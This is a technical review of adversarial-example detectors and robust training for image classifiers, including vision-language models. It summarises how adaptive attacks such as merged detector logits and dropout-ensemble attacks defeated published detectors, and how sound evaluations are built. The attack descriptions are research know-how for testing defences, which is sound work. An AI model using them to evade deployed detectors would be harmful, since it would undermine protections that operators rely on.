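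Certified detectors are useful for comparison because a weak attack cannot inflate their scores. On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector at 8/255 came within 2 points of a certified classifier at 4/255. With both radii doubled, the scores were 32% and 33%. These results are consistent with the factor of two that the theorem predicts, but two comparisons are limited evidence, and certified scores also depend on how tight the proofs are.

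### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 4 links a detector to a classifier that may have to search an enormous space for every rejected image, and nobody has shown how to do that search quickly for a neural network. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that any detector fails. If slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones, a fast and highly robust detector could exist without any practical breakthrough in classification. Other researchers have proved that robust classification is computationally hard for some artificial problems, and the theorem doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector for those.

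Tramèr answers that the amount of training data, not computation, seems to limit robustness. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and falls short only on new ones. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for one artificial task, greater robustness requires more examples regardless of computation. Since the construction adds no training data, a detector that implied a record-breaking classifier would have achieved robustness that nobody else had reached with the same data.

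This argument is weaker than it was in 2022, because later classifiers gained robustness from huge amounts of computation and artificial images. But those classifiers used the computation in training, while Tramèr's classifier takes a finished detector and uses computation only to search around each input. We still have little reason to think that such a search would help much. The theorem is therefore best used as a warning that a detector implying a record-breaking classifier needs much harder testing before anyone accepts its claimed robustness.

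### Ten detectors against informed attackers

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Even when the attacker was unaware of the detector, six were much less effective than their designers had believed. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple images.

The detector of Grosse and colleagues did much better against attackers who did not know about it than against those who did. It is a digit classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial examples, which it learns from attacked training images. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks by an unaware attacker. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the eleven-class network directly, looking for the smallest change that would make it output a chosen digit, and succeeded every time. The average l_2 size of the change was 2.26, only about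 10% more than the 2.05 for the undefended network. Attackers who had to train their own copy of the detector on different data still succeeded 98% of the time.

When the detector is a separate network, the attacker can merge it with the classifier into one function. Carlini and Wagner kept the classifier's logits and added one for "adversarial":

adversarial logit = (detector score + 1) × highest class logit

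The detector's score is positive when it raises the alarm. If the attacker's chosen class has a logit of 8 and the detector's score is 0.5, the adversarial logit is 12, so the combined function labels the image adversarial. If the attacker lowers the score to −0.5, the adversarial logit drops to 4 and the function outputs the chosen class. An ordinary attack on this combined function therefore looks for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. It defeated a separate detector by Gong and colleagues every time, with an average change of 2.31.

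Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that attacked digits differ from clean ones in the components of an image that normally vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of MNIST images, which is almost always pure black. Ordinary attacks slightly brighten a few border pixels, but an attacker can avoid changing those pixels. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, where images have no such border.

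The detector that best resisted attack came from Feinman and colleagues. It ran the network many times with a random selection of units switched off, a technique called dropout, and rejected images whose output varied too much. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of attacks that did not take the detector into account. It also caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed to evade it. That attack struggled because the detector's score depended on softmax values, which range over several orders of magnitude, so the search could not balance fooling the classifier against lowering the score. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the score from the attack. They sampled several versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for an image that all of them would label as the chosen class, since the output hardly varies if every version agrees. This attack succeeded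 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still could not see them.

Had Carlini and Wagner stopped after their first attempt, the detector would have appeared to catch most informed attacks.

### Defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, meaning a test against an informed attacker, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether those tests were good enough. They attacked 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. For most, accuracy fell to that of a model without the defence. Two of the 13 were detectors, one by Roth and colleagues and one by Yu and colleagues, that rely on how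 an image responds to disturbance. Both groups had run their own adaptive tests.

The attacks that succeeded used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. The defenders often tested with a loss function that did not measure whether an attack succeeded. Suppose an attacker adds the classifier's loss to a reward for evading the detector. The search can raise the total by increasing the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer, while the detector still flags the image. Even a perfect search would then return images that fail. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack.

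Against detectors that examine a network's internal features, they often had a different goal, which was to alter the input until its features at some layer matched those of a real image from another class. A detector that checks for abnormal features then finds normal ones, and the classifier usually gives the input that image's label.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" found that no single attack worked on all 13 defences it studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Standard attacks do not target the detector, so a detector that survives a collection of them has passed a weaker test than a classifier with the same score.

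### What a sound test requires

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends designing the adaptive attack after the defence is final, and designing a new one if the defence changes. It also recommends combining attacks image by image. If one attack defeats a detector on half of the images and another defeats it on the other half, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can use both defeats the detector on every image.

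An attack used to test a detector has to try to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. Before the attack, the tester should use clean inputs to set the alarm threshold at a stated false-positive rate, and then keep it fixed. Otherwise a detector can appear to catch everything by rejecting too many inputs. The tester should also confirm that every altered image stays within the permitted distance of the original.

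Finally, the results have to include how often the attack fooled the classifier. An attack that tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once may do neither, and the detector should get no credit for that. If 50% of attempts fool the classifier and the detector accepts 40% of those, the attacker succeeds in 20% of attempts. Given only the 40% or only the 20%, readers could not tell whether the detector was effective or the attack was weak.

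Many papers instead report the AUC (also written AUROC), which measures only how often an attacked image scores higher than a clean one. A detector with a high AUC can still be useless. For example, if every attacked image scores higher than 98% of clean images but lower than the remaining 2%, the AUC is 98%, yet a detector whose threshold allows 1% false positives catches no attacks. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

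Even a false-positive rate of 1% may be too high when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector has a false-positive rate of 2%. Among a million inputs there are 100 attacks and 999,900 clean inputs, about 20,000 of which set off the alarm. If the detector catches every attack, only 100 of about 20,100 alarms are real, or one in 200. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, and measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of clean images. False alarms matter less if rejection causes little trouble, for instance if the user only has to take another photograph, but they matter a great deal if a person has to investigate each one.

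### Detectors of 2026

Several detectors from 2026 protect vision-language models, which process images together with text. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* presents one of them, SAEgis, for a model that describes pictures. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal values as a few active features from a large set, here 64 out of 32,768. SAEgis finds the 256 features that respond most strongly to attacked images compared with clean ones, and flags an image when too many of them are active.

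The detector's threshold is set to target a 2% false-positive rate. When the training and test images came from the same collection, a version that combined three layers caught 97% of attacks on average. But the false-positive rate was higher on new kinds of image. In one test, the detector took its features and threshold from medical images and was applied to everyday photographs. It caught all 100 attacked images, but only 81.9% of the images it flagged had been attacked. The test included 100 clean images, so it wrongly flagged about 22 of them instead of the targeted two. The threshold was set using only 100 clean images, so two or three unusual ones could shift it.

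More seriously, none of the attacks took SAEgis into account. An attacker with access to the model could add a penalty for activating the 256 features. Until someone tries this, the result is comparable with the 98.5% that Grosse and colleagues' detector achieved before Carlini and Wagner attacked it.

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, tested their detector against informed attackers. It covers models such as CLIP, which turn images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, with a picture's embedding close to that of its description. The embeddings of attacked images tend to be far from those of clean ones. One version of GeoDetect measures the average distance from an image's embedding to its ten nearest neighbours in a random batch of clean images. Another estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, a quantity called local intrinsic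 dimensionality.

The informed attacker knew the model and the scoring rule but not which clean images the detector would use for comparison. On a task of matching pictures with captions, the AUC of the nearest-neighbour version fell from 96–100% to 51–74% for most combinations of model, dataset and attack. The low end of that range is barely better than guessing. The dimensionality version did better, with an AUC mostly between 70% and 95%, but it dropped to 32% for one CLIP model.

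Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains robust, but the nearest-neighbour results contradict this. There are also reasons to be cautious about the better results. For some attacks on models that merge images and text, the AUC of the dimensionality version rose when the attacker took the detector into account, in one case from 74% to 90%. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack, so knowing about the detector cannot make the attacker worse off. The adaptive attack was therefore badly optimised in these cases, and the lower figure is the better estimate of the AUC against an informed attacker. The adaptive results are also given only as AUCs, without a detection rate at a fixed threshold.

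### Testing a batch of inputs

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a whole batch of inputs at once by comparing it with a set of images known to be clean. It uses two statistics. One measures how widely the images' internal features are spread, and the other measures how those features vary when random noise is added to each image. To set the threshold, the method pools the two sets, splits the pool in half at random many times, and records how much the halves differ by chance. This guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5% for batches of ordinary clean images.

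Their informed attacker used PGD at an l_∞ radius of 4/255 to fool a CIFAR-10 network and lower the combined statistic at the same time. The test flagged 81.8% of batches of 10 attacked images, 99.8% of batches of 20, and every batch of 30. The statistics were much weaker separately. A test of the spread alone flagged every batch of 10 from an unaware attacker but only 18.6% of those from an informed one. It is apparently hard for an attacker to make many images look normal in both respects, although the detection rates don't show how many of the images that evaded detection still fooled the classifier.

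These batches contained only attacks. When 80% of a batch of 50 was clean, the combined test flagged 35.0% of batches, even though the attacker was unaware of the test. Zhou and colleagues point out that as the share of attacks approaches zero, the detection rate falls to the false-positive rate. At one attack in 10,000 inputs, a batch of 50 would usually contain no attack. The method also cannot identify which input in a flagged batch is the attack, and a harmless change in the kind of images can trigger it. It suits a service that wants to detect someone sending many adversarial images in a row, but it would probably miss a single well-chosen attack.

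### Detectors trained against informed attacks

A detector that reads a network's internal features normally becomes useless when its owner replaces the network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, adapt an existing detector to a new network by learning small corrections to the new network's features. They tested the adapted detector against four attacks of size 8/255 that targeted the classifier and the detector together. The attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 9.0%, and the detector's average AUC was 87.7%.

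At a fixed threshold, however, only 70.8% of the detector's decisions were correct, and the study does not report how many of the mistakes were false alarms. If half of the test images were attacked, the detector could have caught every attack but rejected 58% of clean images, or accepted every clean image but missed 58% of attacks.

The attacks also look weaker than they could have been. More steps should help an attacker, but the 100-step attack left the AUC at 91.2%, while the one-step attack lowered it to 83.6%. The extra steps may have just increased the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, a fault that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found in earlier tests.

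The same two researchers ran a more informative test in November, in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026). They left the classifier unchanged and trained a copy of it, the verifier, on attacks generated during training. Each attack is designed to make the classifier choose a wrong class, make the verifier miss the right one, and keep the image's internal features typical of the wrong class. The verifier learns to give the original label despite the attack. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the class the classifier chose.

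They set the threshold on clean images and measured a false-positive rate of 5.1% to 5.6% on new ones. Between 96.4% and nearly 100% of the attacks fooled the classifier, and every attacked image stayed within its limit. The table shows how many of the successful attacks the verifier accepted. The last column gives results for four older detection scores, each tested against an attack aimed at it. STL-10 is a collection of photographs in ten classes.

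| Images | Verifier, l_∞ of 8/255 | Verifier, l_2 of 3 | Older scores, l_∞ of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% | 98–100% |
| SVHN | 57% | 95% | 97–99% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% | nearly 100% |

Training on attacks that target the verifier accounts for almost all of the improvement. In one CIFAR-10 run, removing this training raised the share of attacks the verifier accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%. Matching internal features made the verifier more accurate on clean images but slightly easier to fool.

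The l_2 test was severe, so its results are less alarming than they look. On CIFAR-10, it used an l_2 ball of radius 3, six times the usual radius, which contains the entire l_∞ ball of radius 8/255. The verifier's training had also included only l_∞ attacks.

This study meets all the requirements of a sound test, and more than half of the l_∞ attacks in it succeeded. An attacker with three independent tries, each with a 57% chance of success, would succeed at least once in 92% of cases. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the verifier caught only about 22% of the attacks on CIFAR-10.

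To compare the verifier with ordinary robust classifiers, we can convert its result into robust accuracy with detection. The classifier labels about 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the system withstands the attack on about 43% of those, so its robust accuracy is roughly 40% at 8/255. Allowing for false alarms, the system accepts and correctly labels about 88% of clean images. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 has almost the same scores, 87% on clean images and 44% under AutoAttack, with one model and no rejections. The best classifier on RobustBench reaches 75% robust accuracy.

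The comparison is rough because the attacks differ. It probably favors the verifier, since each attack had to produce one particular wrong class, while any wrong class may count as a success for AutoAttack. By Theorem 4, 40% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies a classifier with 40% at 4/255, which is easy to believe because it is far below the state of the art. The 2026 detectors with higher scores got them against attackers who did not know about the detector, in tests that left out the false-positive rate, or on batches made up entirely of attacks.

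## Can a model be trained against both kinds of error?

Training a model against both kinds of error has worked only partly so far, and mainly on handwritten digits. A small network trained on both kinds of adversarial example at once correctly classified 79% of the sensitivity-based ones and 71% of the invariance-based ones. Most other training methods target one kind of error, and their designers have seldom measured the other.

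Training against both kinds of error is difficult mainly because invariance-based examples need new labels, which no program can supply reliably. Researchers have therefore either asked people to label the examples or looked for training methods that don't need the new labels.

### Training on relabelled digits

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, used human labels. They trained a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers, the design Mądry and colleagues had used. They generated sensitivity-based examples with PGD at an l_∞ radius of 0.3, and invariance-based examples with Tramèr and colleagues' program for turning one digit into another. Ten people labelled 500 of the invariance-based images, and the most common answer became the label. Another 500 kept the label of the original digit.

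They tested each network on the 10,000 ordinary test digits, on 100 PGD images, and on 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand. For the hand-altered digits, they counted an answer as correct if it matched the label people gave.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Sensitivity-based | Invariance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
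| Standard, then altered digits with starting labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| PGD, then altered digits with starting labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Standard, then altered digits with people's labels | 95.0% | 0% | 77.9% |
| PGD, then altered digits with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD images and people's labels at the same time | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Keeping the starting label made the results worse because it taught the network the error that the training was meant to remove. If the program turns a 3 into a 5 and the label stays "3", the network learns to call that 5 a 3. Many altered images resemble ordinary digits of the new class, which probably explains why the standard network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%, below random guessing. The PGD-trained network lost much less accuracy. This may have been because it already gave many of the altered images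 their starting label, so the wrong labels changed it less.

When people supplied the labels, training in sequence did less damage but still undid part of the earlier training. The network's accuracy on PGD images fell from 88.9% to 52.1%, because the second stage contained none of these images and nothing in the loss preserved its resistance to them. In simultaneous training, every round included 1,000 new PGD images along with the 500 relabelled digits, so the network had to fit both.

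Simultaneous training is a compromise, since the PGD-trained network did better on sensitivity-based examples and the standard network did better on invariance-based ones. Rauter and colleagues therefore calculated a combined score. If a share ψ of all attacks is invariance-based, the score is

ψ × (accuracy on invariance-based examples) + (1 − ψ) × (accuracy on sensitivity-based examples)

When ψ is one half, meaning an equal mix of attacks, the simultaneous network scores 75.0%, only 1.6 points more than the PGD-trained network's 73.4%. The standard network scores 40.0%. The simultaneous network has the highest score of the three whenever ψ is between 0.43 and 0.90, but nobody knows what the mix of real attacks would be.

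Training on relabelled digits never raised accuracy on invariance-based examples above the standard network's 80%. It only recovered some of the accuracy lost through PGD training. Accuracy also fluctuated from round to round. After 923 rounds, the simultaneous network reached 87% on sensitivity-based examples and 76% on invariance-based ones, but those figures are probably optimistic because Rauter and colleagues picked that round after seeing the test results.

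The test sets are too small for precise comparisons. With 100 images, a rate of 71% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 71% and 80% could be largely chance. Figures such as 57.9% and 88.9% can't be shares of 100 images, which leaves some doubt about how the team counted. The handmade digits are also an easier test than they seem. Tramèr and colleagues describe 50 made at a radius of 0.3 and 50 at 0.4, and people gave a new label to only 57 of the 100. If Rauter and colleagues used this set, a network that always kept the original label would score 43%.

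### Moving class information into the logits

Collecting human labels for photographs would be expensive, so a loss that needs no new labels would be more practical. Jacobsen and colleagues proposed one in 2018 for their fully invertible network, whose unused output numbers had been enough for a second classifier to recognize digits. The new loss, called independence cross-entropy, trains the network to prevent this:

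min over θ, max over φ of E[ −log p_s(y) + log p_n(y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's parameters and φ those of the second classifier. The term p_s(y) is the softmax value of the correct class y computed from the logits, and p_n(y) is the value that the second classifier assigns to y from the unused numbers.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards correct logits. Training the second classifier raises the second term by making p_n(y) larger, while training the network lowers it by making the unused numbers less helpful to that classifier. The term is −0.05 if the second classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, and −2.3 if it can only guess among ten digits. An invertible network loses no information, so it cannot discard the evidence about the digit. The training is meant to move that evidence into the logits.

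Jacobsen and colleagues justify the loss with information theory. The mutual information I(y; z) measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. Let z_s be the logits and z_n the unused numbers. Together they contain everything in the image x, so

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

The last term is what the logits add for someone who already knows the unused numbers. Ordinary cross-entropy only increases I(y; z_s), which reaches its maximum as soon as one convenient feature gives the class away. If training also reduces I(y; z_n) to zero, all the information about the class has to come from the last term. They proved that the logits then keep all the class information that remains in the images after an attacker has altered them. The proof needs three assumptions:

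- Training has removed all class information from the unused numbers.
- The alteration does not make the unused numbers more informative about the class.
- Knowing the unused numbers does not make the logits more informative than they are alone.

The second assumption can fail even when training is perfect. Suppose every training image contains a planted code for its digit. A network could put the code in its logits and store the difference between the digit and the code in its unused numbers. This difference is always zero during training, so the second classifier learns nothing from it. If an attacker removes the code and the network encodes its absence as zero, the difference equals the digit, so the unused numbers now identify the digit and the logits contain no information about it.

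The theorem also concerns information, which is different from accuracy. Logits that always favoured the digit after the correct one would contain full information about the class but give the wrong answer every time.

Training only partly met the first assumption. The second classifier's error rate rose from 0.34% with the ordinary loss to 27.7% with the new one, so it still recognized almost three-quarters of the digits. The error rate of the logits hardly changed, at 0.38% compared with 0.39%. With the new loss, when Jacobsen and colleagues kept the logits of one image and gradually replaced its unused numbers with those of another, only the digit's style changed. With the ordinary loss, the same procedure had turned it into a different digit.

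They also tested the loss on their MNIST images where a planted pixel or background texture revealed the digit during training but not at test time.

| Network and loss | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 38 percentage points, but they are comparing an invertible network trained with the new loss to a ResNet, and about 17 of those points come from the invertible design. When the invertible network was used in both cases, the new loss reduced the error by 22 points on images with the planted pixel and by 14 on those with textures. The network trained with the new loss still misclassified a third of digits that had lost one irrelevant pixel.

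This method addresses excess invariance, including invariance to changes much larger than an l_p ball allows. It does not directly address sensitivity, and Jacobsen and colleagues did not report robustness to l_p perturbations. It also depends on an invertible network, because an ordinary one can discard information instead of moving it into the logits.

### Rotating and shifting the training images

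A simpler way to stop a network from relying on a misleading feature is to vary that feature at random during training. In the artificial task that Tramèr and colleagues used to explain excess invariance, only the feature x₁ determines the true label. Randomizing all the other features in the training data would force a network to use x₁. With real images, this requires knowing which changes leave the label the same, but small rotations and shifts of a digit are safe choices.

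Tramèr and colleagues combined such changes with adversarial training on MNIST. For each digit, they tried ten random combinations of a small rotation and a small shift, ran 40 steps of PGD on each, and kept the image with the highest loss. This takes ten times as many gradient steps as running PGD once per digit. For radii of 0.25 and above, training did not reliably converge unless the team started at 0.2 and raised the radius in steps of 0.05.

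As one would hope, the networks became less robust to the combined attack as the radius grew. Rotated and shifted digits lie closer to digits of other classes, so at a large radius the balls around them contain images that people would label differently. A network cannot easily keep its prediction constant within every such ball. Training on ordinary MNIST hides this conflict because the tidy, centred digits are far apart. Designers could therefore treat low robust accuracy on rotated and shifted images as a sign that the chosen radius is too large.

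On digits altered by 0.4, the networks trained with rotations and shifts matched human labels more often than networks trained without them. But those trained at large radii still matched human labels less often than an undefended network did. The test also favoured this method, because the program that altered the digits used rotated and shifted images of other digits. The method addresses both kinds of error, since it keeps PGD in the training, but it only reduces the extra invariance that PGD causes.

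### Changing the radius from image to image

Training with a single large radius lowers accuracy on photographs. With *SORA* (2026), a fast form of adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 87.9% at a training radius of 4/255 to 79.9% at 8/255 and 67.7% at 16/255.

One response is to focus on small radii everywhere. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* suggests that small perturbations are more dangerous because people overlook them, whereas people can usually identify the cause of a failure at 8/255. This reasoning applies only when someone looks at the images. A small radius also leaves the model unprotected against larger changes that people would notice but consider harmless.

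Another response is to give each image its own radius. Addepalli and colleagues describe a method by Sitawarin and colleagues that does this using the margin, the gap between the softmax value of the correct class and the highest value among the other classes. During training, PGD stops as soon as another class's value exceeds the correct class's by a set amount. With a set amount of 0.2, the attack on an unclear picture of a frog might end after two steps, when the network gives 0.5 to "deer" and 0.3 to "frog". A clear picture might go through all ten steps and end up much farther from the original. The set amount increases as training proceeds, so the attacks become stronger. A related method, friendly adversarial training, stops the attack after the network has misclassified the image a set number of times.

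Both methods avoid training the network on images that are too hard for it at that stage. However, the stopping point depends on the network's prediction, which may not change when a frog has begun to look like a deer if the network is too invariant. The attack would then continue, with the image still labelled "frog".

### Adjusting the label as well

Addepalli and colleagues tried to treat perturbations that preserve the true label differently from those that change it. In their oracle-aligned adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the perturbation radius stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of the epochs, then grows steadily to its maximum of 16/255 at the end. Up to 12/255, the method follows TRADES, with an extra step that perturbs the network's parameters. Beyond 12/255, it alternates between two kinds of training example.

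1. To find changes that preserve the label, the attack raises the loss while keeping the altered image close to the original in LPIPS, the measure of perceived similarity. The network learns to give the altered image the same output as the original.
2. To find changes that may alter the label, an ordinary gradient attack perturbs the image at a radius of at least 16/255. The method then shrinks this perturbation to the current radius. The network learns to give the resulting image a mixture of its outputs on the original and on the more strongly perturbed image.

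The target for the second kind of example is α f(x) + (1 − α) f(x + δ), where δ is the larger perturbation. Suppose the network assigns "frog" 0.9 and "deer" 0.05 on the original image, and 0.2 and 0.7 on the perturbed one. With α = 0.8, the target is 0.76 for "frog" and 0.18 for "deer". Standard adversarial training would set the target for "frog" to 1. The mixed target allows the network's confidence to fall as the image changes, although in this example "frog" is still the most probable class in the target.

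The next table compares the methods for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks in the last column, Square and Ray-S, do not use gradients. Their perturbations seldom make an image look like another class, so at 16/255 the original label is usually still right.

| Training method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Square and Ray-S, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.4% | 48.7% | 25.4% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 84.4% | 48.1% | 23.2% |
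| Margin-based stopping | 81.0% | 49.1% | 26.4% |
| TRADES | 80.5% | 49.4% | 26.2% |
| TRADES with parameter perturbation | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% |
| Oracle-aligned | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% |

The oracle-aligned network has the best robust accuracy at both radii and loses almost no accuracy on unaltered images. The gain is greater with a larger network, which reaches 58.0% under AutoAttack and 35.3% in the last column, compared with 56.2% and 30.9% for TRADES with parameter perturbation.

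Removing the LPIPS term and the mixed target lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3 points but raised accuracy under a strong gradient attack at 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9%. Gradient attacks at this radius sometimes change what the image shows, so the full method's slightly lower accuracy under attack may reflect answers that correctly changed with the image. But the tests always count the original label as correct, so they don't show whether the network changed its answer where people would.

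The method clearly reduces sensitivity and is meant to reduce invariance too. Its weakness is that it uses the network's own output in place of human judgement. If the network is already insensitive to the features that turn a frog into a deer, its output on the strongly perturbed image will still favour "frog", and so will the target based on that output.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) also allows the output to change inside the ball, but only gradually. TRADES penalizes any difference between the outputs for an image and its perturbed copy, while the newer method encourages the difference to grow in proportion to the perturbation. If the full perturbation lowers the logit for "frog" from 9 to 7, half of it should lower the logit to about 8. This should avoid sudden jumps near the decision boundary and reduce the drop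 in accuracy. The predicted class must still remain the same, so the method does not help when a perturbation changes an image's true class.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, varied both the radius and the label. They first sorted each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images by the network's confidence in the correct class. Lowering the radius from 8/255 to 4/255 for only the four lowest-confidence images in each batch raised accuracy by 1.1 points on unaltered images and by 0.5 points under PGD. Raising the radius for such images could make training collapse, leaving the network with almost no resistance to attacks other than the one used in training.

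Their method therefore gives images a radius of up to 12/255 when the network is confident about them, and as low as 4/255 when it is uncertain. With the settings they chose, the formula changes the radius noticeably for only about eight images at each end of the batch, and the other 112 or so keep a radius of about 8/255. When the network misclassifies a perturbed image, the method also raises the training target for the original class and lowers the target for the wrong class the network finds most likely.

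With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method reached 60.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 56.4% for TDAT, the fast training method on which it builds. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, the two were level at 48.08% and 48.06%. The method therefore probably made the network harder for PGD to attack without making it much more robust. The variable radius contributed little, since removing it lowered accuracy by about 1 point on both unaltered and PGD images.

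Zhao and colleagues' method addresses sensitivity and the loss of ordinary accuracy. They did not test for excess invariance, and their adjustments could make it worse. The method gives an image a larger radius when the network classifies it with high confidence, but a network can be very confident that an image shows a 3 even if changing 20 pixels would turn it into a 5. If a perturbed frog has begun to look like a deer and the network classifies it as "deer", the new target trains the network more strongly to output "frog".

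### Training a model to abstain

A model that may reject an input does not have to give the right label everywhere in the ball. In 2020, Stutz and colleagues applied this idea in confidence-calibrated adversarial training. The attack searches for a perturbed image that the network confidently misclassifies. The training target assigns all probability to the correct class for an unaltered image, and moves towards equal probability for every class as the perturbation approaches the edge of the ball. The network should therefore become uncertain as inputs move away from familiar images, and remain uncertain beyond the ball. In use, the system rejects any input whose highest softmax value is below a threshold.

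Rectified rejection, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, relies on softmax values adding up to 1. Suppose a network gives "dog" 0.7. The softmax value of the true class is then 0.7 if the image shows a dog and at most 0.3 if it shows anything else. Whenever the highest value is above one half, a threshold of one half on the true class's value would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The true class is unknown when the system is in use, so an extra part of the network learns to estimate that class's softmax value. How well the method works depends on this estimate, which an attacker can also try to manipulate.

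The verifier g of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, which decides whether to accept the answer of a separate classifier f, trains on the loss

L(g(x), y) + 1.5 · L(g(x̃), y) + 0.5 · D(f(x), g(x))

The attack searches within an l_∞ radius of 8/255 for an x̃ that misleads both networks. The first two terms train the verifier to give the correct label to the unaltered image x and the original label to x̃. The last term keeps the verifier's softmax values on unaltered images close to the classifier's, with D measuring the difference between them. Each class has its own rejection threshold.

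While rejecting about 5% of clean images, the verifier accepted 57% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10. This share hardly depended on the search method. It was 57.5% and 57.1% for two attacks that were not used in training, one of which started from AutoAttack's images. A version of the verifier trained on attacks that did not have to imitate the internal features of the wrong class accepted only 51% of PGD attacks designed to fool it.

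The verifier alone labelled 85.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier. Keeping the two networks separate therefore preserves the classifier's more accurate labels, but requires running both networks on each input. The classifier remains easy to fool, so the system's security depends entirely on the verifier.

All three methods are designed to catch errors caused by sensitivity. The verifier might even confirm errors caused by excess invariance, because its training rewards it for giving the original label to every altered image in the ball. If someone redrew a 3 as a 5 within the ball, a verifier trained this way on digits would tend to confirm the classifier's answer of "3".

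Confidence-calibrated training is better suited to this problem, since low confidence near the edge of the ball would be sensible for a redrawn digit. But its attack searches for images that the network confidently assigns to a class other than the original label, so it would tend to miss a redrawn 3 that the network still classifies as a 3. One could add such images to the training set with equal probability for every class as the target. This would need less human labelling than Rauter and colleagues' method, because people would only have to confirm that the digit was no longer a clear 3, without agreeing on what it had become.
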